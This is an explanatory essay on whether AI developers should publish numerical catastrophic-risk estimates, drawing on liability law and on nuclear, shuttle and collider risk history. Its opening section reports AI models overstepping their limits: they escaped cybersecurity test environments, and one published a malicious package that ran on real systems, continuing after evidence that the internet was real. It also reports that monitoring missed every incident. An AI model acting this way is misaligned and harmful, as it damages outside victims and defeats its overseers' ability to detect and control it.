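On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic began to search its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Mowshowitz therefore overstates the problem by describing these as 141,006 cases of unintended access. By July 24, staff had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from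 April. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew the models were connected to the internet. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the attacks either. This review missed the fourth incident, which dated from January.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two reasons for the delay. The company had relied mainly on the test environment's configuration to contain the models, and it generally checked only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Representative Greg Casar asked whether anyone at either company had seen unusual activity before July 23, and complained that Anthropic's earlier reply had not answered this.

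Anthropic confirmed in its September system card that the incidents contributed to its higher misalignment rating. They also tested the assumption that the company would notice if its models did something seriously wrong. Its routine checks caught none of the four incidents. If the four were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of catching such an incident would be about 53%. But they all came from the same partner's tests, so they provide less evidence than four independent incidents would, and the true rate could be higher. The result is also weak evidence of how often Anthropic would catch such incidents in its internal coding work, which it monitors more closely.

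Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. Its researchers then edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, and reran the model from various points. The model still attacked, and stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, and says it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions from the models' statements.

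### Whether numbers would have exposed the errors

An overall probability would not have exposed either error. If Anthropic had published "0.05%" in February instead of "very low", the figure would have given nobody a reason to check the contractors' filters. A numerical risk model could have omitted the contractor platforms just as easily as the verbal analysis did.

With numbers, however, readers could have seen the size of the correction. Suppose Anthropic had estimated that its filters missed 1% of dangerous requests, then learned that 5% came through a channel with no filters. The overall share missed would be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6%. The estimated risk from these requests would be six times as high, even though the filters worked as expected on the 95% that passed through them.

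For some claims, precise words are as easy to check as numbers. "Our filters run on all traffic" is false if the filters don't run on contractors' conversations, and showing that doesn't require a probability. The rud.is analysis similarly calls the risk ratings the least interesting part of Anthropic's report and finds the descriptions of incidents more useful, because they contain specific claims that someone could prove false.

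Numbers help more when a claim is a matter of degree. Anthropic's statement that its safeguards are "likely" to prevent harm is compatible with four undetected incidents. If Anthropic had instead estimated a 90% chance of detecting any serious incident within a month, the chance of missing all four would be one in 10,000 for independent incidents and about one in ten for incidents with a single shared cause. The estimate would look doubtful either way, though readers could argue about which assumption was closer to the truth.

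Publishing a range of estimates could also have shown how far Anthropic's staff disagreed. According to The Next Web, Claude wrote in a review included in the company's August report that the decision to raise the misalignment rating was "genuinely contested inside the company". Senior staff argued on both sides, but readers can't tell whether their estimates differed by a factor of two or 50.

Anthropic could turn its concern about undiscovered faults into forecasts that can be checked within a year. For example, it could estimate a 40% chance of finding another important safeguard that had been off for at least a month. Several such forecasts in each report would eventually show whether the company was well calibrated about its own mistakes. But it could make its forecasts look better by searching less thoroughly, so outsiders would need to do some of the searching.

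## Whether writing down a number increases legal exposure

If a developer published a 40% chance of finding another disabled safeguard, critics could check the forecast, but lawyers could also quote it. If people then died because a safeguard was off, their families could tell a jury that the company had thought another disabled safeguard quite likely and kept its models running. Fear of such lawsuits would give developers a reason to leave probabilities out of their reports, whatever they think about precision or accountability.

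### How a number could hurt its author

In the United States, people harmed by a product can sue for compensation and sometimes for punitive damages, which are extra payments meant to punish a company and deter others. They could use a published probability to help show that the developer foresaw the harm and accepted it. They could also use it to help prove negligence, since courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

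The developer in the earlier invented case expects about 2.6 deaths a year from chemical attacks. Suppose it had turned down a $5-million-a-year monitoring system that would have halved that risk, preventing about 1.3 expected deaths a year. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reports that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one expected death at $9.1 million. At that value, the system would provide a benefit of nearly $12 million a year, so the developer's own estimate would make its refusal look negligent. If the system had cost $50 million a year, the same estimate would support the developer's defense.

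Opponents could also call a number false or misleading. A catastrophe alone would not prove an estimate of 0.1% wrong, but an internal document in which the company's specialists put the risk at 2% would be much more damaging.

A regulator can act on a number more easily if there is a limit to compare it with. A developer that promises not to release any model with an annual risk above 0.1%, then releases one whose risk it estimates at 0.3%, has documented its own breach. A developer that promises to keep the risk "low" and then rates it "low" is much less likely to do so.

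### The Ford Pinto memorandum

In 1972 a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind on a freeway. The driver died, and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. A jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages, which a court later cut to $3.5 million. The case became famous for a Ford memorandum that compared the cost of safer fuel systems with the value of the lives they would save. Ford put the costs at $137.5 million and the benefits at $49.6 million, valuing each death by burning at $200,000.

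Many accounts say Ford decided to leave the Pinto's fuel tank unsafe on the basis of this calculation. The psychologist MacCoun, replying to Viscusi in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* (2000), writes that it was Ford's basis for rejecting an $11 alteration to each Pinto. In an essay for Belt Magazine, Gavin calls it a "secret internal memo" that put a price on burning to death in a Pinto.

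Ford wrote the memo in 1973, after Grimshaw's crash, in response to a fuel-system rule that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was considering. It dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear impacts, and covered vehicles from every manufacturer, not only Pintos. The $137.5 million was the cost of changing 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each. The $200,000 figure followed NHTSA's 1972 estimate of what a death cost society, although Viscusi traces it to typical court awards.

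The memo still had a serious flaw, because it valued each death at $200,000, far less than people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. Valuing each of the almost 200 deaths at $700,000 would have been enough to reverse the result. According to Viscusi, lawyers used the memo in court to portray Ford as callous, even though it concerned a different kind of accident.

Lawyers later used a General Motors memo in a similar way. In 1973 an engineer, Edward Ivey, calculated that preventing every fuel fire would be worth about $2.20 per new car to the company. He added that a human life was "really beyond value", but this caveat did not protect the company when six people who had been severely burned in a Chevrolet Malibu sued. Their lawyers said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. In 1999, 26 years after Ivey wrote the memo, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive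 damages.

It's hard to tell from these cases how much juries were punishing the analysis rather than the design. Viscusi chose cases in which the companies had analyzed the risks, so there is no comparison group of similar crashes without an analysis. Courts also reversed some of the punishment. In a case over a Ford seat belt, a Texas court threw out the punitive damages because NHTSA's own analysis had found that kind of part acceptable.

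### Experiments with mock jurors

An experiment can keep the accident the same and change only what the company did beforehand. Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) gave 489 people eligible for jury service one version each of a fatal car accident case. In the main versions, a safer electrical system would have cost $400 per vehicle, or $40 million in total, and prevented ten expected deaths. The victims' families had already won $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since corrected the design. Participants read standard jury instructions, then decided whether to award punitive damages and, if so, how much.

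Viscusi also ran a follow-up with 206 people, in which the company either ignored its analysis or better explained why it did such studies.

| What the company had done | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000, based on court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, as NHTSA then did | No lower | $10 million |
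| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company ignored (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an account of how similar studies had improved safety (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

Whether the company had done an analysis made little difference to whether participants wanted to punish it, but an analysis greatly increased the punitive damages they awarded. Strangely, they punished the company most heavily when it valued lives most highly and followed the government's method. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million acted as an anchor, a starting figure that participants felt they had to exceed to make the company take safety more seriously.

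A developer that publishes a verbal rating most resembles the company that did no analysis. That company had thought there might be some risk but "did not believe it would be significant", and its median penalty was a tenth of the one for the company that followed NHTSA's method. But the companies that did an analysis in the experiment put a price on human life and used it to reject a safety improvement. A developer that states an annual risk of 0.3% does neither, and it gives jurors no dollar figure to exceed. It would come closer to what the participants punished if it published expected deaths next to the revenue it would lose by delaying a model.

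MacCoun accepts the findings for the sake of argument but says that such experiments can't show how large an effect would be in real trials. Participants decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate, and groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. MacCoun also doubts that hindsight bias explains the results, because every participant knew about the accident. They may have thought it wrong to trade lives for money, in which case better explanations of risk analysis might not change their minds. The most encouraging result for companies, the drop from 85% to 76%, could be due to chance, since each group had about 100 people.

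### What the current rules require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties appear in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. When a large frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. For models it uses internally, it must send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These internal-use summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The law doesn't require a number or a particular format in either kind of summary.

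The law also forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerely believing a careless estimate would not be enough. An honest estimate with documented reasons should qualify even if it later looks much too low, though the law sets no test for whether a probability is reasonable.

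According to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The same maximum applies to a developer that fails to publish a required document or breaks its own safety framework. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly lists amendments that reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception.

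A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The jury's award against General Motors was 4,800 times that penalty. If a developer's lawyers advise against publishing a probability, victims' lawsuits are probably a stronger reason for that advice than SB 53.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act into line with California's law. The text published by the New York State Senate has the same ban on false or misleading statements and the same good-faith exception. Both laws let developers describe risk in words.

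Penalties in New York can be higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write more detailed rules. The act also does not limit any rights or remedies under existing law (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*), so a developer that complied fully, and whose estimate met the good-faith test, could still face a lawsuit from victims.

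The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for more analysis but less public disclosure. Signing it is voluntary, but is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The estimate can be qualitative, semi-quantitative or quantitative, and can take the form of a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. A developer could therefore comply by calling a harm "unlikely" and its impact "high".

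The full assessment goes to the EU's AI Office. The public gets at most a summary with a high-level description of the results, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The two state laws and the code don't require a developer to publish a probability.

### The risks of words and silence

California's ban on misleading statements applies to words as well as numbers. If a developer's specialists privately estimated the annual risk at 5% and the company published "very low", the Attorney General could argue that the company misled the public. SB 53 also protects employees who report violations, which makes it harder for a company to hide such a discrepancy.

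A developer that wanted only to avoid penalties would probably still describe the risk in words, because words are harder to contradict than numbers. An internal estimate of 1% plainly contradicts a published figure of "below 0.1%", but a company that had published "very low" could argue that 1% fits that description. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) find in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether companies have kept them. They add that what counts as a violation of a company's own framework under SB 53 "remains legally unclear".

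In a lawsuit after a catastrophe, the advantage of not giving a number would be smaller. The phrase "very low but not negligible" already shows that the developer foresaw the danger. Victims' lawyers could also ask for internal documents, including Anthropic's unpublished "rough estimates" of expected harm. They could try to introduce Evan Hubinger's public figure of more than 10%, although it concerned AI in general. If a company has already written down an estimate internally, publishing it only makes existing evidence easier to find.

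Saying nothing about a known danger can be worse than describing it in words or numbers. In 2014 General Motors paid a $35 million fine, the maximum, for failing to report faulty ignition switches that had caused at least 13 deaths. The company had told staff to keep words such as "defect", "safety" and "catastrophic" out of their reports, and NHTSA included the list of forbidden words as an exhibit in its order. In Viscusi's study, 85% of participants wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish something about their assessments, whether in words or numbers.

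A documented estimate can also help show that a company took reasonable care. A record of the inputs, the outside reviews and the precautions that followed would give a developer more to show a court than the words "very low". But this helps only if the company acted on its findings. A developer that estimated a 3% annual risk, identified a cheap safeguard and didn't install it would have been better off in court without the record, although the public would have been no safer.

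### What is known about developers' motives

Anthropic doesn't list liability among its reasons for using words rather than numbers. In its February 2026 report, it says it covers SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in separate documents. That shows it considered the statute when choosing its terms, but not that it left out probabilities for legal reasons.

Claims about legal motives are therefore inferences from incentives. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, but admits not knowing what works in court. Viscusi similarly suggests that General Motors learned from earlier verdicts to suppress frank discussion of safety, but concedes that nobody has established the causal link.

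The timing suggests that SB 53 is not the original reason companies use verbal ratings. Collman and colleagues found no provision for probabilities in five companies' frameworks in April 2025, months before California enacted the law. Fear of ordinary lawsuits could still have played a part. Anthropic also published percentage ranges for novel weapons in August 2026, when the law's ban on misleading statements was already in force. Those ranges left out how much Claude would contribute, so they carry less legal risk than an estimate of the company's own residual risk. A cautious lawyer might have recommended leaving out Claude's contribution, but it is also the hardest part to estimate, so either legal caution or the difficulty could explain the omission.

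Internal legal advice or testimony from former employees would be better evidence. A change in the law could also help settle the question, because if a state barred the use of honest estimates in lawsuits and developers still described the risk only in words, fear of liability would be a less convincing explanation.

### Protecting honest estimates

Viscusi proposes such a protection for car makers, a safe harbor that would shield companies that meet certain conditions. A company would have to follow the methods that federal agencies use and value lives as the Department of Transportation does. If its analysis then showed that a safety feature was not worth the cost, the company could use the analysis in its defense, but victims' lawyers could not introduce it separately. The protection would not apply if the company left out a feature that its analysis showed was worth the cost. Viscusi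 adds that companies could file their analyses with the department, which might review and approve them.

A safe harbor for AI developers would need different conditions. Federal agencies have established methods for weighing the cost of a seat belt against the lives it saves, but no comparable method for estimating the chance of a catastrophe from a misaligned model. Lawmakers could instead make protection depend on how developers reached their estimates, for example by requiring companies to disclose their inputs, record staff disagreements and allow outside review. Without such conditions, a company could choose inputs that produce a low estimate, such as 0.01%, and still receive legal protection.

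Lawmakers would also have to decide how far the protection went. A rule that only kept the estimate from a jury would protect the company much less than one that excused its conduct. Under the first rule, victims could still sue over a filter that had been off for eleven months, and they wouldn't need a probability to do so. The good-faith exceptions in California and New York are narrower still, because they apply only to each state's own ban on misleading statements.

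Developers could file their estimates confidentially instead of publishing them. California already uses confidential filing for internal models, and the EU's AI Office receives fuller assessments than the public does. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential safety reports. If those reports included numerical estimates, officials could compare developers without making each figure public. This resembles the closed sessions that Collman and colleagues would accept.

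Keeping an estimate confidential prevents public scrutiny, which is a large part of the case for numbers. It may not remove the legal exposure either, because a document exempt from public-records requests may still be used in a lawsuit. A developer could preserve some scrutiny by filing its full estimate privately and publishing a broad range. But if the range were misleadingly low, the private filing would be evidence against the developer.

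Lawmakers could also raise the penalties for failing to report a danger. Viscusi calculates that the 13 ignition-switch deaths alone would have justified a penalty of $118 million, more than three times the maximum that NHTSA could impose. If a company risks billions in punitive damages for analyzing a danger but only millions in fines for failing to report it, its lawyers have a reason to discourage the analysis.

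## What numerical risk estimates did in other hazardous industries

Car makers came to fear their own risk figures, but the nuclear industry has published its figures for half a century. Both sides of the debate over AI risk estimates cite the nuclear industry. Murray and colleagues borrow its engineers' methods, while Stirling treats its estimates as a warning. The space shuttle and particle colliders are also useful tests, because in both cases people estimated the probability of rare disasters and outsiders later scrutinized the estimates.

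### The Reactor Safety Study

The first attempts to estimate the chance of a reactor disaster went badly. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts that some of the experts consulted for a government study in 1957 refused to give a probability, because any number would suggest that the probability could be known. In the mid-1960s a contractor produced estimates ranging from one in 100 million a year down to one in 10 quadrillion. At the lower figure, a reactor would run, on average, for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a catastrophe. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power at the time, saw that these numbers were useless.

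In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began a much larger study under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The work took three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over the old commission's regulatory work, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team combined event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches each time a safety system either works or doesn't. A fault tree traces the failure of one of those systems back to the faults that could cause it. In an invented example, emergency cooling fails if two pumps both break down or if the power goes out. If each pump fails 5% of the time, independently, and the power fails 0.75% of the time, the cooling fails in about 0.25% + 0.75%, or 1%, of emergencies. If a pipe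 breaks once in 1,000 years, the core melts this way about once in 100,000 years.

These diagrams let the team estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened. Commercial reactors of the relevant kind had run for only about 200 reactor-years, with no meltdowns, but engineers had records of how often pumps and valves failed. The team put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 a year for the 100 reactors it expected the country to have by about 1980.

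The executive summary featured more reassuring figures. It put the yearly chance of those 100 reactors causing an accident with 1,000 or more deaths at one in a million, the same as the chance of a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American population center. The NRC's press release called the risk "very low compared with other natural and man-made risks". The head of the old commission had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice in poker. Critics objected that anyone can calculate poker odds exactly, while the reactor estimates were very uncertain.

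### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

In 1977, after complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review Rasmussen's study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had allowed for its probabilities being off by a factor of five in either direction, which would put the chance of a core melt between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

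The reviewers couldn't tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low. It might be too high because it left out operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, as they had during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, or too low because it dealt poorly with common-cause failures. Lewis later said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the group was sure only that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty.

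Science Applications, Inc., an industry contractor, disagreed about the estimate but agreed about the error bars. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12 and had made its error bars too small by a factor of 13.

Lewis and colleagues also complained that readers could hardly follow any calculation through the report, which made it difficult for other experts to check. But they called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with much confidence that the chance of a core melt was far below the limit set by operating experience. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, which by the 3/n rule only supports a rate below about one in 100 per reactor-year. The study's figure was 200 times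 lower, a difference that came entirely from the analysis.

In January 1979 the NRC told Congress that it was withdrawing its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The commission still allowed its staff to use the method to compare designs and rank possible accidents. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, writes that one senior official recalled the decision having a chilling effect on the staff.

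Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A pump failed, a relief valve stuck open, and cooling water slowly drained out. Misleading instruments led the operators to shut down pumps that the reactor needed. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk, when most safety work concentrated on large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding. Official inquiries after the accident called for more use of probabilistic methods, and the study's reputation recovered.

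The prediction was less exact than this suggests. The team had analyzed a different reactor design, and Bartel notes that it had not identified a sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps. The accident also did not support the estimate of one in 20,000. If American reactors had run for 500 reactor-years by then, that estimate would have implied only about a 2.5% chance of a core melt so soon. The accident did support the study's ranking of dangers, which the NRC could have acted on even if every probability in the study had been ten times too low.

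### The 1986 safety goals

Before 1975 the NRC and its predecessor judged reactors by whether they could survive a list of "credible" accidents. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, acknowledges that regulators using this approach accepted some residual risk without quantifying it. After Three Mile Island, an advisory committee proposed numerical limits, and the commission argued over them for several years.

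The final policy of 1986 sets two goals in words. Nuclear power should add no significant risk to people's life and health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The policy also expresses these goals as two numerical limits. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes. If ordinary accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the limit on the risk of prompt death is one in two million per year.

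The NRC's 1983 trial policy set a target of less than one large core melt per 10,000 reactor-years. The NRC later dropped that target, but asked its staff to examine a guideline of one large release of radioactivity per million reactor-years. It said that the goals could not be the sole basis for licensing a plant, and that engineers should still provide several layers of protection in case the calculations were wrong. The advisory committee wanted the NRC to use the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations were adequate, not to pass or fail particular plants.

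These goals have a gap, because a limit on prompt deaths hardly covers an accident that contaminates farmland and empties towns. In 1980 the advisory committee had discussed the loss of land and water but proposed no limit for it. Still, anyone who thinks 0.1% is too lenient, or that the goals leave out something important, can say exactly what should change.

### Predicted and recorded meltdowns

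Nuclear power has now run long enough for critics to compare predictions about accidents with the actual record. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight core-damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four in 14,766. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix on how Japan and the United States use such assessments, contains the relevant prediction for Fukushima, where three reactors melted down after the 2011 tsunami.

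| Source of the figure | Core-damage accidents per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Later American and German assessments | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 2,900 |
| Operator's assessments for Fukushima | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Makers' estimates for two new designs | 1 in 1,400,000 and 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Worldwide record, Rose and Sweeting | 1 in 3,700 |
| Worldwide record, Raju | 1 in 1,900 |

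The worldwide record is therefore between five and eleven times worse than the 1975 estimate and hundreds of times worse than the makers' estimates for new designs. Raju concludes that the industry's figures are wrong "at a very high confidence level".

The dispute is partly over whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three, a question that also arose with Stirling's figures. Rose and Sweeting count one. Raju counts three, because each reactor contributes its own years of operation to the total. Raju's method suits estimates of how often cores melt, while Rose and Sweeting's suits estimates of how often disasters happen. Their lists of accidents have only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in common. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) calls it astonishing that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no historical database of the events it rates for severity.

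A larger problem is that the predictions and the record concern different reactors. Rasmussen's team studied two American plants cooled by ordinary water, but Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a very different type. American reactors had one meltdown in the 3,731 reactor-years to the end of 2011. An estimate of one in 20,000 gives a 17% chance of at least one meltdown in that time, so the American record hardly contradicts it. Even the worldwide rate of one in 3,700 is only just outside the team's range, which went up to one in 4,000.

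Defenders of the newer estimates can also argue that reactors have become safer. Rasmussen's team warned against applying its figure to plants built over the following 25 years. But the risk of core damage would need to have fallen by a factor of several hundred or more to reconcile the makers' estimates with Raju's count. Rose and Sweeting found that the rate of all known incidents and accidents fell by much less, from about 1% per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010.

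At Fukushima, the estimate of one in a million covered only events that began inside the plant, so it left out earthquakes and tsunamis. Analysts also assessed each reactor separately and assumed that it could borrow power from its neighbor, which Units 1, 2 and 3 couldn't do after the tsunami. The tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup generators at once. Raju illustrates how unlikely that would be if the generators failed independently. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that exactly 12 would fail would be about one in 100 billion.

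The Fukushima estimate may have been reasonable for the events it covered. But it would have badly misled a reader who didn't know its scope, whether it was written as "one in a million" or "extremely unlikely."

### The space shuttle

NASA used fault trees in the 1960s but moved away from them because the results were so uncertain. Yet by the time the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, NASA managers were putting the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reported both estimates in an appendix to its findings. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

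The engineers had some evidence for their figure. A safety officer had found 121 failures in about 2,900 earlier launches of solid-fuel rockets, or one in 24. Feynman thought that a mature design might fail one time in 50, and that exceptional care might get this below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. The managers had no comparable record. NASA argued in one document that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success had to be very close to 100%, which confuses how safe a vehicle needs to be with how safe it is.

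In his 1988 memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?*, Feynman describes asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would end a flight. The engineers' answers came to roughly one in 200, one in 200 and one in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it, and that NASA judged reliability from past experience, quality control and engineering judgement. He gave a figure of one in 100,000 only after Feynman pressed him for a number.

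The manager's written answer named sensible kinds of evidence and would have suited a risk report. The engineers might well have agreed with it. Until he gave a number, nobody in the room could see that he and his staff disagreed by a factor of several hundred, or ask what he knew that they didn't.

Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. The losses of Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia killed 14 people. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the true risk was one in 100 per flight. The shuttle is a rare case in which experience settled a dispute about the probability of a disaster, because the risk was high and NASA flew often enough.

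The shuttle is also a useful example for critics of numbers. The managers' figure gave false comfort, and so did another number. Before Challenger's last flight, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed its booster rockets to about a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Officials called this a safety factor of three, which made a warning sign sound like a safety margin. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion, so its presence showed that they didn't understand what was happening.

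Better risk estimates might have changed who flew on Challenger. The crew included Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher NASA had chosen to show that the shuttle was open to ordinary citizens. A test pilot might accept a one-in-100 chance of death, but a space agency would find it much harder to ask a teacher to accept that risk. The engineers' estimates did little good while NASA based its public case on the managers' figure.

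### Particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, some people worried that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists had no record of such accidents to work from, so they looked at cosmic rays, which have struck the Moon and other bodies at high energies for billions of years without destroying them.

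Two groups used this to calculate upper limits on the chance of catastrophe, not best estimates of it. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found that the chance was below one in 50 million. The most cautious limit from Brookhaven's own reviewers was about one in 100,000. The Brookhaven group thought theoretical arguments alone ruled out a disaster, so it gave a loose numerical limit alongside a very strong assurance in words.

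Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, criticized the use of these bounds in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). The CERN group and other commentators, at first including the Brookhaven reviewers, had suggested that the bounds were reassuring by themselves. Kent multiplied them by the world's population, then about six billion:

6 billion × 1/50,000,000 = 120 deaths

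6 billion × 1/100,000 = 60,000 deaths

Few laboratories would get permission for an experiment by arguing that its expected death toll was no more than 120. Kent argued that to be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards, the risk of a global catastrophe would have to be below about one in 10¹⁵ a year, even without counting future generations. This limit is millions of times stricter than the bound the CERN group had found comforting.

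Kent objected that physicists had called a bound on the collider's risk small without first asking how small it needed to be, though he did not show that the collider was dangerous. He could make this objection because they had published the bounds, and anyone could repeat his multiplication. If they had only called the risk "negligible", he could only have asked what the word meant.

When CERN reviewed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, its experts relied more on comparison with natural collisions than on an overall probability. They calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's experimental programs on Earth, and vastly more elsewhere in the universe, and concluded that there was no basis for concern. Because a dangerous particle made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider could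 be slow enough to stay, they also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such particles and have survived. The remaining risk was mostly that the argument itself contained an error, which is why Ord and colleagues used the collider as an example.

The collider experts could draw on a natural experiment much larger than their own, which no AI company can do. But Kent's question also applies to the conditional upper bounds that an AI developer might publish. A bound such as "below 1% a year" is informative only if someone has decided, preferably beforehand, whether 1% would be acceptable.

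### What AI developers lack

Several circumstances helped analysts in these cases. The table compares them with the position of frontier AI developers.

| | Reactors | Space shuttle | Colliders | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure data | Records for pumps, valves and other parts | About 2,900 earlier rocket launches | Billions of years of cosmic rays | Tests of filters and monitors, and a few years of incidents |
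| Stability | Plants run for decades | One basic design for 30 years | Laws of physics don't change | New models every few months |
| Independent regulator | Yes, from 1975 | No | No | Limited |
| Adversary | Sabotage possible | Not a main cause of risk | None | Central to misuse, and possibly to misalignment |

Failure data helped most where engineers could break a system into familiar parts. A valve in a reactor resembles thousands of other valves, so their failure records can help engineers estimate the probability of an accident nobody has seen. AI developers have some comparable parts, including filters, access controls and monitors, but they have no such record for a new model's tendency to pursue hidden goals.

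The NRC could also keep learning about the same reactors. By 1990 it had about 15 more years of research and operating data for a successor to the 1975 study. An AI developer's evidence goes out of date much faster. One of the benchmarks behind SaferAI's ransomware model was outdated within nine months, and a new training method could make even a long record of safe behavior irrelevant.

An independent regulator mattered because it could overrule people with an interest in a low risk estimate. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to persuade the public that reactors were safe, and in Wellock's account the probabilistic method became more useful once free of that pressure. NASA judged the safety of its own shuttle until an outside commission reviewed it after the first disaster. Anthropic and OpenAI, much like the Atomic Energy Commission, assess the products they also promote. California and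 New York require large developers to publish safety information, but neither law creates a body that licenses models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors.

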